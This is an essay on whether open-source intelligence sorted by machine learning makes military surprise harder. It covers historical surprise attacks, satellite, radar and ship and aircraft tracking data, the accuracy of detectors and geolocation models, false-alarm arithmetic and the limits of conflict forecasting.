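# Machine-Learning Open-Source Intelligence and Military Surprise

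## What military surprise and open-source intelligence are

Military surprise means catching an opponent unready because they expected no attack, or expected it at another time, in another place or by other means. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn only from publicly or commercially available information, such as commercial satellite images and the position signals that aircraft and ships broadcast. By late February 2026, the American build-up around Iran had been publicly visible for weeks, and *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, had listed two aircraft carriers and 16 surface warships. On the morning of 28 February, Israel used American intelligence about a meeting of senior officials to strike the leadership compound in central Tehran, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards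 (Williams, *'Thought they'd never be caught'*, AFP, 2026).

Anyone with an internet connection could watch the forces gather, yet the attack caught its targets at a meeting. To judge whether this is the usual result when an attacker prepares in public, we first need to define some terms, because a target can be surprised in different ways.

### Kinds of surprise

Strategic surprise occurs when the target did not expect an attack at all, or did not expect one from that enemy in that period. Israel suffered it on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria opened the Yom Kippur War. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) traces much of the failure to an informal checklist that Israeli intelligence called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to hold off a counterattack deep into its territory. Egypt had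 also held exercises beside the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, so massed troops there looked routine. Two days before the attack, it made it known that it had sent 20,000 reservists home. Israel had planned on 48 hours' notice, enough to mobilise its own reserves, but it did not order a partial call-up until the morning of the war.

In a tactical surprise, the target expects an attack but is wrong about its time, place or method. In June 1967, for example, the Egyptian air force expected Israel to strike at dawn. The historian Eric Hammel describes pairs of MiG fighters patrolling the Sinai frontier from 4:00 to 7:35 a.m. while other pilots sat in their cockpits at the ends of the runways. The Israeli aircraft arrived at 7:45, after the last patrol had landed and the pilots had gone to breakfast. The Egyptian commanders were on the road, stuck in traffic according to the Center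 for Israel Education's *Six-Day War*.

Definitions of strategic surprise differ. In *Strategic Surprise*, an essay for the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, the military historian Azar Gat calls any surprise at the very start of a war strategic, which puts the 1967 and 1973 Arab-Israeli wars in the same class. That suits his purpose of counting wars that opened with a surprise attack, but it combines two failures that need different remedies. A government that misjudges whether war is coming needs to understand its enemy better, while one that misjudges the hour of attack needs defences that can stay alert for longer.

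Pearl Harbor is a borderline case between tactical and strategic surprise. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, ten days before the Japanese attack, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. The surprise was tactical because they were wrong about the place, though writers often call it strategic because its consequences were so large. The strategist Thomas Schelling blamed the failure of "a remarkably well-informed government" to foresee its enemy's next move, in a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

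### What surprise buys

In 1967, Israel destroyed 318 Egyptian aircraft on the ground and four in the air, across 19 airfields, in under three hours, according to *Israeli Air Superiority in the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (Jones, 1996), a paper for the US Naval War College. Israel kept back only 12 aircraft to defend itself, which would have been reckless unless the Egyptian air force was going to be caught on the ground.

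Surprise can also let an attacker catch leaders exposed, as in Tehran, and defences unprepared. On 7 October 2023 Hamas broke through the Gaza border in about 30 places while the Israeli units there were at half strength for a holiday. In a Military Strategy Magazine article on the ideas of the late strategist Michael Handel, James Wirtz explains that war is ordinarily a duel in which a plan has to survive the other side's resistance. Complete surprise temporarily removes that resistance, so a weak force can do things it could never do against an alert enemy. Once the defender responds, the balance of forces counts again, as it did when Israel invaded Gaza.

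Wirtz also takes from Handel the paradox that the more reckless a plan looks, the more readily its victim dismisses evidence of it, and so the safer it becomes for the attacker. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of Hamas's plan at least a year before Hamas attacked and judged it beyond the group's abilities.

### Warning

Warning is a judgement that an attack is likely, made early enough to act on. Copple uses a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. A state must collect a sign of the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must hear the analysis and decide whether to act, and the action they choose must fit the threat. If any step fails, the response fails. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, radar on Oahu picked up the incoming aircraft at 7:02, about an hour before the attack, but the lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers flying in from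 the mainland. Better radar would not have helped him, because the failure was in interpretation. Open sources mostly improve collection, and their value depends on the later steps.

Interpretation is hard partly because wars have a low base rate, meaning they rarely happen. Gat quotes an image from Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, of a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that always predicts no war. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row. An analyst who always agreed with it would also be right on almost every day, but would fail to predict the start of a war.

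Military preparations can be visible and still have an innocent explanation. The victims in the following three cases could all see the troops. In 1990 American satellites showed the Iraqi army massing near Kuwait, but the American and Kuwaiti governments took this for pressure in a dispute over an oil field. In 1968 the Soviet Union presented its build-up around Czechoslovakia as an exercise. In 1941 Stalin interpreted the German build-up partly as defensive. Betts (1982) adds in *Surprise Attack* that Stalin had abundant warning and hoped to avert the invasion by avoiding anything that looked like provocation.

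### Covert operations

A covert operation hides who is behind it. According to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide for the US Congress, US law defines covert action as an activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, in which the government intends that its own role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. A clandestine operation hides the activity itself. The difference matters for open-source work because a covert operation can take place in full view.

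In the summer of 1974, the CIA tried to recover a Soviet submarine that had sunk with three nuclear-armed missiles six years earlier, northwest of Hawaii, in water more than three miles deep. The agency persuaded the billionaire Howard Hughes to lend his name to the cover story that its recovery ship, the Glomar Explorer, was mining manganese nodules from the sea floor. Soviet ships watched it for much of the month or so that it worked over the wreck. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the secret came out through a burglary at an office that held the documents, and then through the press in early 1975. American law excludes intelligence collection from "covert action", so AZORIAN was covert only in the everyday sense. It still shows how an operation can stay secret while being watched, because the Soviet crews could see the ship but had no reason to doubt the story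 about it.

### The open sources and their limits

**Optical satellite images** are photographs taken from orbit in daylight. Their usefulness depends on resolution, the size of the smallest object that can be distinguished, and revisit time, the gap between one satellite view of a place and the next. In the Reuters article *Satellite images show more aircraft at Saudi airbase used by US forces*, Cartier, Whalley and Laguna (2026) counted 27 aircraft, 11 of them large with swept wings, in a medium-resolution image from 17 February 2026. A high-resolution image taken four days later showed at least 43 and was detailed enough for an imagery analyst, William Goodhind, to identify 13 refuelling tankers and six airborne radar aircraft. The article credits these counts to people and mentions no machine learning.

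Satellite images often don't arrive in usable form. BlackSky's *The access paradox in commercial ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) lists the ordinary reasons: cloud, a bad viewing angle, other customers' orders ahead in the queue, and delivery after the decision has been made. BlackSky sells satellite images, so it has no motive to exaggerate how often they fail. Even a perfect image leaves out a lot. Ayoush (2026) notes in *What Satellite Images Don’t Tell Us*, a study of Chinese construction opposite Ladakh in northern India, that a building may be plainly military with no sign of which unit occupies it.

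**Synthetic aperture radar** makes images at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it records at many points along its path, which simulates a much longer antenna than any satellite could carry. The space-industry newsletter Payload reported that the American company Capella Space used it in February 2022 to follow the Russian advance towards Ukraine. The images show how strongly surfaces reflect radar, so metal vehicles tend to stand out and painted markings do not appear. Reading them takes training.

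**Radio-signal mapping** locates transmitters. Satellites in different positions pick up the same emission, and small differences in its arrival time and frequency show where it came from. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* describes how Ukraine used data from the American company HawkEye 360 to find Russian units by the GPS jammers they were running. A unit can avoid detection by staying silent, and false signals can also mislead an enemy. On the way to Pearl Harbor, the Japanese fleet kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic to suggest that the carriers were still at home.

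**ADS-B** is the signal by which an aircraft broadcasts its identity and position, and hobbyists with cheap receivers feed it to public tracking websites. Two days before the strike on Tehran, The Aviationist (2026) published a list of one day's American military transport flights, sorted by call sign. Flight data shows an aircraft's track and sometimes its type, but not its orders, and a military crew can switch off the transponder that sends the signal. When a dozen F-22 fighters left Virginia heading east, the defence news site TWZ wrote that Britain was probably their first stop but that it could not be sure.

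**AIS** does the same job for ships. Houthi forces in Yemen used it to choose targets in the Red Sea, where they attacked roughly 50 vessels between November 2023 and June 2024. CSIS notes that switching AIS off gives merchant ships limited protection, since they keep to predictable routes and an attacker can work out the rest from earlier tracks. False positions are harder to deal with. An investigator told Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) that ships smuggling stolen grain often hide or fake their positions, and that his team used satellite pictures to find them.

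**Social media posts**, and video generally, can show details that overhead images lack, such as faces, vehicle markings and unit badges. The Ukrainian company Molfar searches for Russian soldiers' posts that reveal where they are. When American F-16s landed in the Azores on 17 February 2026, photographs by local aircraft spotters helped Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Amasses More Airpower in Middle East with Dozens of Fighters* identify them as a South Carolina unit that specialises in destroying air defences. Knowing the unit's speciality is a better guide to the aircraft's likely use than knowing how many there are. Posts can also be old, staged or fabricated, and a government can block them, as Iran did in early 2026 with a near-total communications blackout.

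**Market prices** differ from the other sources because they reflect what people believe or know rather than where forces are. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 30 cents, traders as a group estimate the chance at around 30 per cent. A sudden jump may mean that someone with inside knowledge is buying or that a rumour is spreading, and analysts cannot tell which from the price alone.

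Analysts learn the most through fusion, which means combining several kinds of data into one assessment. Ayoush located regular army troops, rather than border guards, at one site near the frontier by matching ridgelines and buildings in a Chinese television broadcast to a satellite image. Similar buildings elsewhere then merited a closer look, though Ayoush warns against assigning them to the same unit. Ayoush did this matching by hand. Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, may be able to sort and match far more material than any person could.

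### From a few states to anyone with a subscription

At first, only superpowers had reconnaissance satellites. The American CORONA programme flew 145 missions between 1959 and 1972, and its first successful one photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than the U-2 spy plane had managed up to then. Washington has licensed private operators since 1992, but as late as October 2001 only one commercial satellite could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution, and the Pentagon bought all its available time. Satellites later became much smaller. Writing for Australia's Lowy Institute in early 2022, a former defence imagery analyst compared the 11-tonne KH-9 spy satellite, which had a resolution somewhat better than 60 centimetres, with two products of 2014: a three-tonne commercial satellite that resolved 30 centimetres, and a batch of 28 "Doves" weighing five kilograms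 each that resolved three metres. Hundreds more followed, and by 2022 anyone with a few hundred dollars could order an image of a quality once reserved for national security. In Ukraine that year, the users included journalists, think tanks and what CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) calls "amateur sleuths". Planet Labs, the San Francisco company that built the Doves, now has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, while the European Copernicus programme provides coarser images for free. Sellers can still restrict access. In April 2026 Planet began releasing images of Iran and its surroundings only case by case, a practice called managed access.

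### Two questions

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis has an incentive to strike first out of fear that the other is about to strike. Transparency, meaning that many parties, including the public, can observe military forces and movements, might strengthen crisis stability by showing a nervous government that no attack is coming. It might also weaken it by showing an enemy where to aim a counterforce attack, which is meant to destroy weapons, especially nuclear ones, before their owner can use them.

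The two questions are whether open sources sorted by machine learning make surprise attacks and covert operations harder to carry out, and whether the transparency they bring makes crises safer or more dangerous.

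## How machine learning turns open data into warning of an attack

Copple's chain from an enemy's preparations to an adequate response has four steps, and machine learning can help with two of them, collecting and interpreting signs of an attack. It doesn't help when a leader refuses to hear the analysis. Satellites, radio receivers and social media accounts supply the raw data. Software marks the objects in the data and compares them with what is normal for the place. An unusual result may prompt a closer look with another sensor, and analysts then combine the evidence to estimate how likely an attack is. Errors at one stage carry into the next, so it helps to know how large they are.

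### Collection

A satellite records only what is on the ground when it passes. As an illustration, suppose that a unit needs three hours to load missiles onto trucks, and that a satellite photographs the place every 12 hours. If the loading could start at any moment, the chance that a pass falls within it is 3/12, or 25%. If cloud hides the ground half of the time, the chance of a usable picture falls to 12.5%. For an activity of length d, a revisit time T at least as long as d, and a share c of cloudy looks:

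Chance of capture = (d ÷ T) × (1 − c)

Now suppose the satellite watches a build-up lasting 30 days. It gets 60 looks, and the build-up stays hidden only if cloud blocks all of them. If each look had an independent 50% chance of cloud, the odds of that would be less than one in a billion billion. But an overcast morning makes an overcast evening more likely. If each five-day spell were either entirely cloudy or entirely clear, with equal odds, there would be only six independent chances to see the build-up, and it would stay hidden about 1.6% of the time.

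For the three-hour activity, 12.5% is probably too high. An optical satellite can seldom use both of two passes 12 hours apart, because one is usually in darkness. Orbits are also predictable, so a commander who knows the pass times can load the trucks between them and reduce the chance of detection to zero. Radar satellites work through cloud and in darkness, which brings the figure back up to 25%, but only a revisit time of three hours or less guarantees an observation.

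The difficulty with social media is its volume. For *A dataset of Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) Tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war*, Niu, Seeberger and colleagues (2024) searched Twitter for posts containing "OSINT" and the name of either country in many languages, then followed mentions and reposts to find more accounts. They collected 1.9 million posts from 1,040 accounts, mostly dating from January 2022 to June 2023, with almost 600,000 images and 300,000 videos. At ten seconds a post, one person would need more than two and a half working years to read the text alone. Only about 29% of the posts named Ukraine or Russia. Automatic sorting made mistakes even on simple tasks. The software that identified languages labelled some 6,500 English posts as Japanese because they were written in capital letters.

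### Finding objects in images

In 2017 Richard Marcum, Curt Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network, software that learns from labelled example pictures, to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. They ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Human analysts needed 60 hours to search the area unaided, but only 42 minutes to check the candidates the network flagged. Both methods were about 90% accurate. The sites were favourable targets because they were fixed and had a distinctive layout, whereas the forces that matter most for warning move around.

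Researchers score detectors by precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the software reports. The detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and a user can trade precision for recall, or the reverse, by changing the threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to count. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), a study of ship detection aboard satellites, normally uses a threshold of 0.30 to balance missed ships against false alarms. For deciding which parts of an image to keep, the researchers lowered the threshold because they preferred storing some empty sea to throwing away a ship. Someone watching for an attack would also rather examine extra false alarms than miss a real object.

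A detector's performance depends heavily on how many pixels each object covers. An F-16 fighter is about 15 metres long, so it spans five pixels in an image with three-metre resolution and 50 in one with 30-centimetre resolution. A KC-135 refuelling tanker, at about 41 metres, spans roughly 14 and 140. This helps explain why Goodhind could name the aircraft types at the Saudi base only from the sharper of the two Reuters images.

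Recall can drop abruptly as pixels get coarser. In the drone flights of *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), it stayed at about 95% over the finest pixel sizes, then fell to 62% in the second-coarsest band and 14% in the coarsest. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), which tested many models on satellite images, found that coarser pixels tended to lower every model's scores, though by much less on some datasets than on others.

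General-purpose vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can lose detail that a satellite has captured. *GeoScope* (2026) gives the example of a 4.5-metre car, which spans 15 pixels in an image with a resolution of 30 centimetres. A scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, about three kilometres across, is too big for such a model to process at full size. If the scene is shrunk to 2.5 million pixels, the car spans only about two pixels. If a small square of the scene is cropped and enlarged instead, the car spans about 45. Searching the scene tile by tile therefore solves the problem, and although it takes more computing, it is not very difficult.

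Specialised detectors do reasonably well on aircraft. Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference*, trained a detector on a public set of satellite images in which military aeroplanes outnumber helicopters by four to one. It did worst on helicopters, with an F1 score (a single figure combining precision and recall) of 0.683. Adding helicopter pictures made with an image generator to the training set raised that score to 0.811. Mean average precision, which summarises precision and recall across confidence thresholds and aircraft types, rose from 77.9% to 82.2%. The work was all done on the ground with existing images. The shortage of helicopter pictures is a mild version of a general problem for warning, since the equipment analysts most want to find often has the fewest training examples.

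Ships are easier to find in radar images at sea than in port, because a steel hull stands out against dark water, while cranes and quays are as bright as ships. *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (2026) measured the effect by keeping the brightest tenth of the pixels in each image. These included 77.6% of ship pixels offshore but only 35.5% near the shore. A trained detector overcomes most of this difficulty, although crowded harbours remain harder for it than open water.

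### Naming vehicles in radar images

Software that could name vehicles in radar images would greatly improve warning, but scores on the standard test may overstate how well neural networks can do this. For more than 25 years that test has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings in each image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground clutter, so the network can identify a vehicle from the texture of the terrain around it.

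Shaya then turned to ATRNet-STAR, a larger and newer set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network scored 90.8% on the full images and 63.3% with the vehicles removed. In the most telling experiment, Shaya trained the network on two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factories, city streets and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training landscapes and 22.8% on the unfamiliar ones. Deleting the background raised accuracy there to 30.8%, so the scenery had been misleading the network. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%.

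Warning of an attack resembles the changed-scenery test much more than the standard one, because an army preparing to attack puts vehicles where they do not normally stand. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved away from the nearest one in the training data, averaging 57% at a 15-degree difference and 26% at 45 degrees. When every vehicle type had a 45-degree gap in its training images, the network scored 22.4%. When only a few types lacked training images at the right angle, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to types with better training coverage. A report could therefore list a rare missile launcher as a common truck.

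Shaya's tests support only limited conclusions because they involved identifying a single vehicle in each image. Noticing that 200 metal objects have appeared in a field is easier, and counting vehicles without identifying them may be enough to reveal a build-up. Telling a rocket artillery battalion from a supply column is harder but reveals the most about the force's purpose.

### What armies are buying

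Armies are buying automated radar analysis anyway, mainly because they will soon have far more images than their analysts can examine. *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland's military ordered software from SATIM, a company in Kraków, in November 2026. The software will analyse images from Poland's own MikroSAR radar satellites, according to Spider's Web's *Wojsko będzie widzieć przez chmury* (2026). Airforce Technology explains that the defence ministry's satellite agency now controls these satellites and has renamed them POLSARIS. Germany adopted SATIM's product earlier. SATIM has a contract to supply the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall for a German radar programme, and XYZ's *Polish eyes in the sky* describes the product as already in use with the German military.

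Most public information about the performance of SATIM's software comes from the company. The software marks each object in an image and gives its class and a confidence level, drawing on a catalogue of nearly 300 military and civilian classes. XYZ reports that an experienced analyst takes from several dozen minutes to more than a dozen hours to analyse a single radar image, and Poland expects several hundred images a day. At two hours each, 300 images a day would require 75 analysts working eight-hour shifts. XYZ gives no error rates. SATIM's founder, Strzelczyk, presented results from an early and very small test in *An Innovative Software for Identification of Objects on Satellite SAR Images*, listing 13 correct identifications out of 15 in an image with a resolution of 0.45 by 0.83 metres, and nine out of 15 in one about half as sharp. The current product may be much better, but buyers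 outside the programme cannot tell without a test on unfamiliar terrain of the kind Shaya ran.

Images from military satellites are not open-source intelligence, but the same software is also used commercially. SATIM analyses images for a fee in partnership with satellite operators, and has long worked with ICEYE, the Polish-Finnish company that sells radar images.

### Change against what is normal

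A count of 40 aircraft means little to an analyst who does not know whether the base usually holds 10 or 50. Change detection compares a place with its own past. In the simplest version, software counts the objects in each image, builds a history for the site and flags counts far outside the usual range.

Another approach compares images of the same place over time instead of counting. In *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025) used Planet's near-daily satellite images at three-metre resolution. They cut each image into tiles about 100 metres across and trained a network, without labelled examples of fires, to compress each tile into 128 numbers summarising how the ground looks. The software reports a change when a tile's numbers shift sharply between an earlier image and a later one. In five cases from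 2024, including a burned market in Omdurman and villages around El Fasher, the method beat three conventional ways of comparing images. The researchers estimate that it can detect fires within about 24 to 30 hours when the sky is clear.

That gives fast news of an attack, not advance warning. The same principle applies to preparations, since a new vehicle park or a freshly dug gun position also changes how a tile looks. But so do harvests, building work and floods, and Atwal and colleagues did not test for military activity.

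A baseline can also mislead. If one image is sharper than the last, software may label aircraft as new when they were there all along. Part of the rise in the Reuters count at the Saudi base may have come from the better second image. An enemy can also shape the baseline on purpose. Egypt held exercises beside the Suez Canal every year, so a program comparing the autumn of 1973 with previous autumns could well have found nothing unusual.

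### Cueing one satellite from another's find

Detecting a change is more useful if a second satellite can look while the change is still under way. In tipping and cueing, a sensor with a wide, coarse view provides the tip, and a sharper sensor follows up. A satellite that detects a ship's radar emissions might cue a radar satellite to find the hull, and then an optical one to photograph it. In the coverage formula, a cue shortens the revisit time for that location. Cutting it from 12 hours to three would raise the chance of catching the missile loading from 25% to 100% in clear conditions, if the cue came before the loading began.

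The radio link to the ground is often the bottleneck. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues note that a small satellite is in range of a given ground station for only 10 to 15 minutes per pass and runs on 10 to 30 watts, too little power to transmit all its images. If the satellite analyses the images itself, it can send a few kilobytes of coordinates instead of gigabytes of image data.

*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs aboard a satellite, CogniSAT-6, and detects changes in the ships it photographs. The software marks the ships in an image and stores the position, length and width of each. When the satellite photographs the same waters a few days later, the software tries to pair each ship in the new image with one in the old. It gives each possible pair a mismatch score,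 which rises with the distance between the two positions and the difference in size, and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total. It then finds the shift in position that most pairs share and discards the pairs that do not fit it. The satellite reports only the ships left unmatched, since the matched ones have presumably not moved.

The researchers tested this by processing seven pairs of images on the ground and three in orbit, ignoring ships under 60 metres long. Precision and recall both exceeded 0.8 for all but one pair. However, a match counted as correct if the two ships were similar in size and position, even if they were different ships. In the worst cases, only about a third of the matches agreed with the identities that ships broadcast by AIS. This hardly matters for commercial monitoring of an anchorage full of similar tankers, but it might matter for warning, because replacing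 one frigate with another of the same length would be recorded as no change.

Ordinary problems caused the worst results. Cloud hid most of the ships off Port Said in February 2026, and the software found nine of the 30 matches that AIS data confirmed. A small error in estimating where the camera was pointing initially reduced both scores for that pair of images to zero, and they recovered only after the researchers removed a filter that relied on the estimate. Castro Traba and colleagues suggest that an unmatched ship could prompt the satellite to take a third picture without instruction from the ground, but they have not yet tried this in orbit.

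### Unusual tracks of aircraft and ships

Each ADS-B or AIS message already contains an identity, a position, a speed and a time, so the signals need no image analysis. Software joins the messages into tracks, learns the usual routes and scores each new track by how far it departs from them. Aircraft that fly long ovals over empty sea may be refuelling tankers on station. A ship whose reported positions imply a speed of 200 knots has a faulty transmitter or is faking its location.

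The number of flights is often more informative than the track of any one flight. Suppose an air base receives ten military transport flights on a normal day and that flights arrive independently. The daily count would then have a standard deviation of about three, and a day with 25 flights would be nearly five standard deviations above normal. Real transport flights come in bunches, so a sensible threshold for a warning would be higher than this calculation implies. Earthquake relief or a unit rotation can also produce the same surge as preparations for war.

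A missing signal is also hard to interpret. Forces about to attack may switch off their transponders, and software can look for gaps in the signal, but in some waters gaps are routine. At Khor Fakkan in the United Arab Emirates, so many ships were not broadcasting that Castro Traba and colleagues could not check their software's matches. Comparing satellite images with signals helps, because a hull without a signal, or a signal without a hull, deserves more attention than a gap alone. Off Dakar, one ship that appeared in both satellite images was not broadcasting at all.

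### Locating and dating photographs

A picture of a missile launcher on a road becomes useful when someone works out where and when it was taken. Ayoush matched ridgelines by hand, but vision-language models can now make a first guess at the location from road markings, vegetation, architecture and the lettering on signs. Several of them guess well enough to be useful, though their answers still need checking.

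In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well general-purpose models could tell where images from two public collections were taken. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr within one kilometre of their true location, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.2%. On a sample of 5,000 street-level images, Gemini named the right country for 66.4% and GPT for 57.9%.

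Jiang and colleagues found that some specialised systems had seemed better because they could copy the location of other pictures by the same photographer. In four of the five benchmarks they examined, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were also in the material the systems had learned from or searched. When those photographers were removed from that material, the share of Flickr photographs that GeoRanker, the leading specialised system on that benchmark, located within one kilometre fell from 25.1% to 12.1%, compared with a control that removed the same number of images at random. The general-purpose models, which do not use this reference material, moved to the top of the ranking. Someone posting from a front line for the first time has no earlier pictures to match, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

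Progress is hard to measure because the tests differ. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported that the earlier GPT-5.2 located 32.6% of photographs to within ten kilometres on another Flickr test, whose pictures come from only 198 photographers.

Analysts more often need to check a location than to find one, since a post usually arrives with a claim about where it comes from, but models are weak at this task. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a stated place. It scored the answers with d′, which measures how well a judge separates true claims from false ones and is zero for guessing. No model reached a d′ of 1 at the tolerance that practical use requires. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would get about 69% right on an even mix of true and false claims. When the models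 wrongly accepted a claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases. In a second task, the models received a true but imprecise hint about the location. They typically repeated the hint when the picture was unreadable, so a false caption can mislead the model an analyst uses to check it.

Dating a picture relies more on ordinary detective work. The time of posting sets the latest possible date, and a search for earlier copies may move that date earlier. Shadows give the time of day once the location is known, weather records can rule days out, and a dated satellite image may show whether a bridge in the background was still standing on a given day. Software speeds up the searching, but the analyst must still decide whether the picture is genuine, because image generators can now produce convincing fakes.

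### What an alarm is worth

Suppose all of these stages feed one warning system, which sounds an alarm in any week when the evidence looks like preparation for an attack. As an illustration, say a certain country has a 0.5% chance of being attacked in any given week, or about one attack every four years. The system sounds an alarm in 90% of the weeks when an attack is coming (its sensitivity) and in 5% of the weeks when none is.

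Over 10,000 weeks, there would be 50 attacks, and the alarm would sound for 45 of them. It would also sound in about 498 of the 9,950 quiet weeks. Of 543 alarms, 45 would be real, or about 8%. The general formula is Bayes' rule, with p for the chance of attack before the alarm (the prior), s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate:

Chance of attack after an alarm = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

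| Prior chance per week | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Detecting every attack would barely raise the probability that an alarm is correct. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would nearly quadruple it. A higher prior helps even more. If the two countries are already in a crisis and the chance of attack is 10% before the alarm, the same alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate raises it to 67%. Even an 8% chance of war in a given week is useful to know about, because it is more than 16 times the normal risk. It might justify extra patrols or a discreet query to the other government, but not calling up reserves every time.

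The last column shows the alarm's precision, which depends on how common the target is. The same arithmetic applies to the detectors earlier in the chain. A detector that scores well on test images full of missile launchers will produce a much larger share of false reports when it searches a province with three launchers.

### Fusion

Combining sources is the obvious way to cut false alarms, but it works only if the sources make independent mistakes. Suppose that a second system has the same 90% and 5% rates and uses entirely different evidence. If both systems raise an alarm in the same week, the chance of attack rises from 8% to about 62%. If the second system raises an alarm whenever the first does, the chance stays at 8%. A large exercise brings vehicles into the open, puts many transport aircraft in the air and gets soldiers posting on social media at the same time, so three sensors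 may all raise a false alarm for the same reason.

The physicist Didier Sornette, known for his work on predicting financial crashes, is much more hopeful. His *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) argues that ship signals, satellite images and social media posts are weak evidence separately but show a coherent pattern when software finds them shifting together. He cites, as an example, reports that Chinese actors used machine learning on open data to follow and anticipate American operations around Iran. The companies MizarVision and Jing'an Technology market this kind of tracking. He also wants to monitor the tone of public debate and the prices on prediction markets. The idea is reasonable, but Sornette does not measure sensitivity or false alarms, and one would expect signals to move together before a well-organised exercise as well as before an attack.

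Governments are buying software that fuses data from many sensors. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for the Maven Smart System from the American software company Palantir, according to Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026). Maven puts the data on one display and helps staff find targets in it. It can shorten the time between a sensor detecting something and a commander seeing it, which is valuable even if it does nothing to make the sensors' errors independent.

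### Why forecasting models miss new wars

The prior had the largest effect in the table, so a model that could estimate it would be useful. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) reviews the many models that forecast armed conflict, which fall roughly into three families. Some use slow-moving facts such as income, terrain and type of government, and can identify which countries are at risk but not when. Some extrapolate from past fighting, and these do best at forecasting on a fine map grid. Others track the topics in news reports to try to catch rising tension. The best-known system, VIEWS, combines all three, but it too has trouble forecasting the beginnings and ends of conflicts.

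These models usually forecast the number of conflict deaths in a country or grid square over the coming months. The test period in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) ran from August 2024 to July 2025, when Ukraine alone had 57,166 recorded deaths and 77 countries had at least one. A model can score well on such data largely by predicting that existing wars will continue. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) used data by grid square and month, in which more than 99% of the entries are zero, and its forecasts were more accurate about the location of deaths than their timing.

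A model may be unable to make any forecast for places at peace. The model in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) extrapolates only from recent fighting, so it considers only zones with deaths in the previous 12 months. It could not forecast the deaths that later occurred in quiet zones, which were about 10% of the total. These include the first deaths in new conflicts, where warning would be most useful.

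The scoring discourages bold forecasts, so giving the model more data would not remove the problem. Suppose a quiet district has a 1% chance of serious fighting next month. If researchers penalise a model by the absolute size of its errors, its best forecast is zero deaths, which is right 99 times out of 100. Training turns the model into Zeira's blue parrot, which always predicts no war. *The geometry of conflict* likewise argues that the reward for correctly predicting a rare onset is too small to outweigh the risk of error.

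Croicu and von der Maase tried to capture more about the decisions behind the fighting by training language models on news reports about pairs of opponents, such as a government and a rebel group. Their models forecast escalation and de-escalation better than models based on conflict history. However, the study covered only the 25 pairs that appeared most often in the news in the second half of 2021, which journalists were already watching. Human-coded conflict data also arrives at least a few weeks after the events, too late to warn of an attack when the build-up lasts a month. An attack by one government on another can also begin with a decision by a few people, with no earlier deaths in the target area for a model to learn from.

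So the prior still has to come from people who follow the politics, with the failings that Israel's "Concept" showed in 1973. *The geometry of conflict* suggests scoring models separately on quiet zones, with a large reward for each onset they predict correctly. Such models would catch more new wars, but because onsets are so rare, they would also raise many more false alarms. Someone would have to decide how many are tolerable.

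## The dispute over whether surprise is ending

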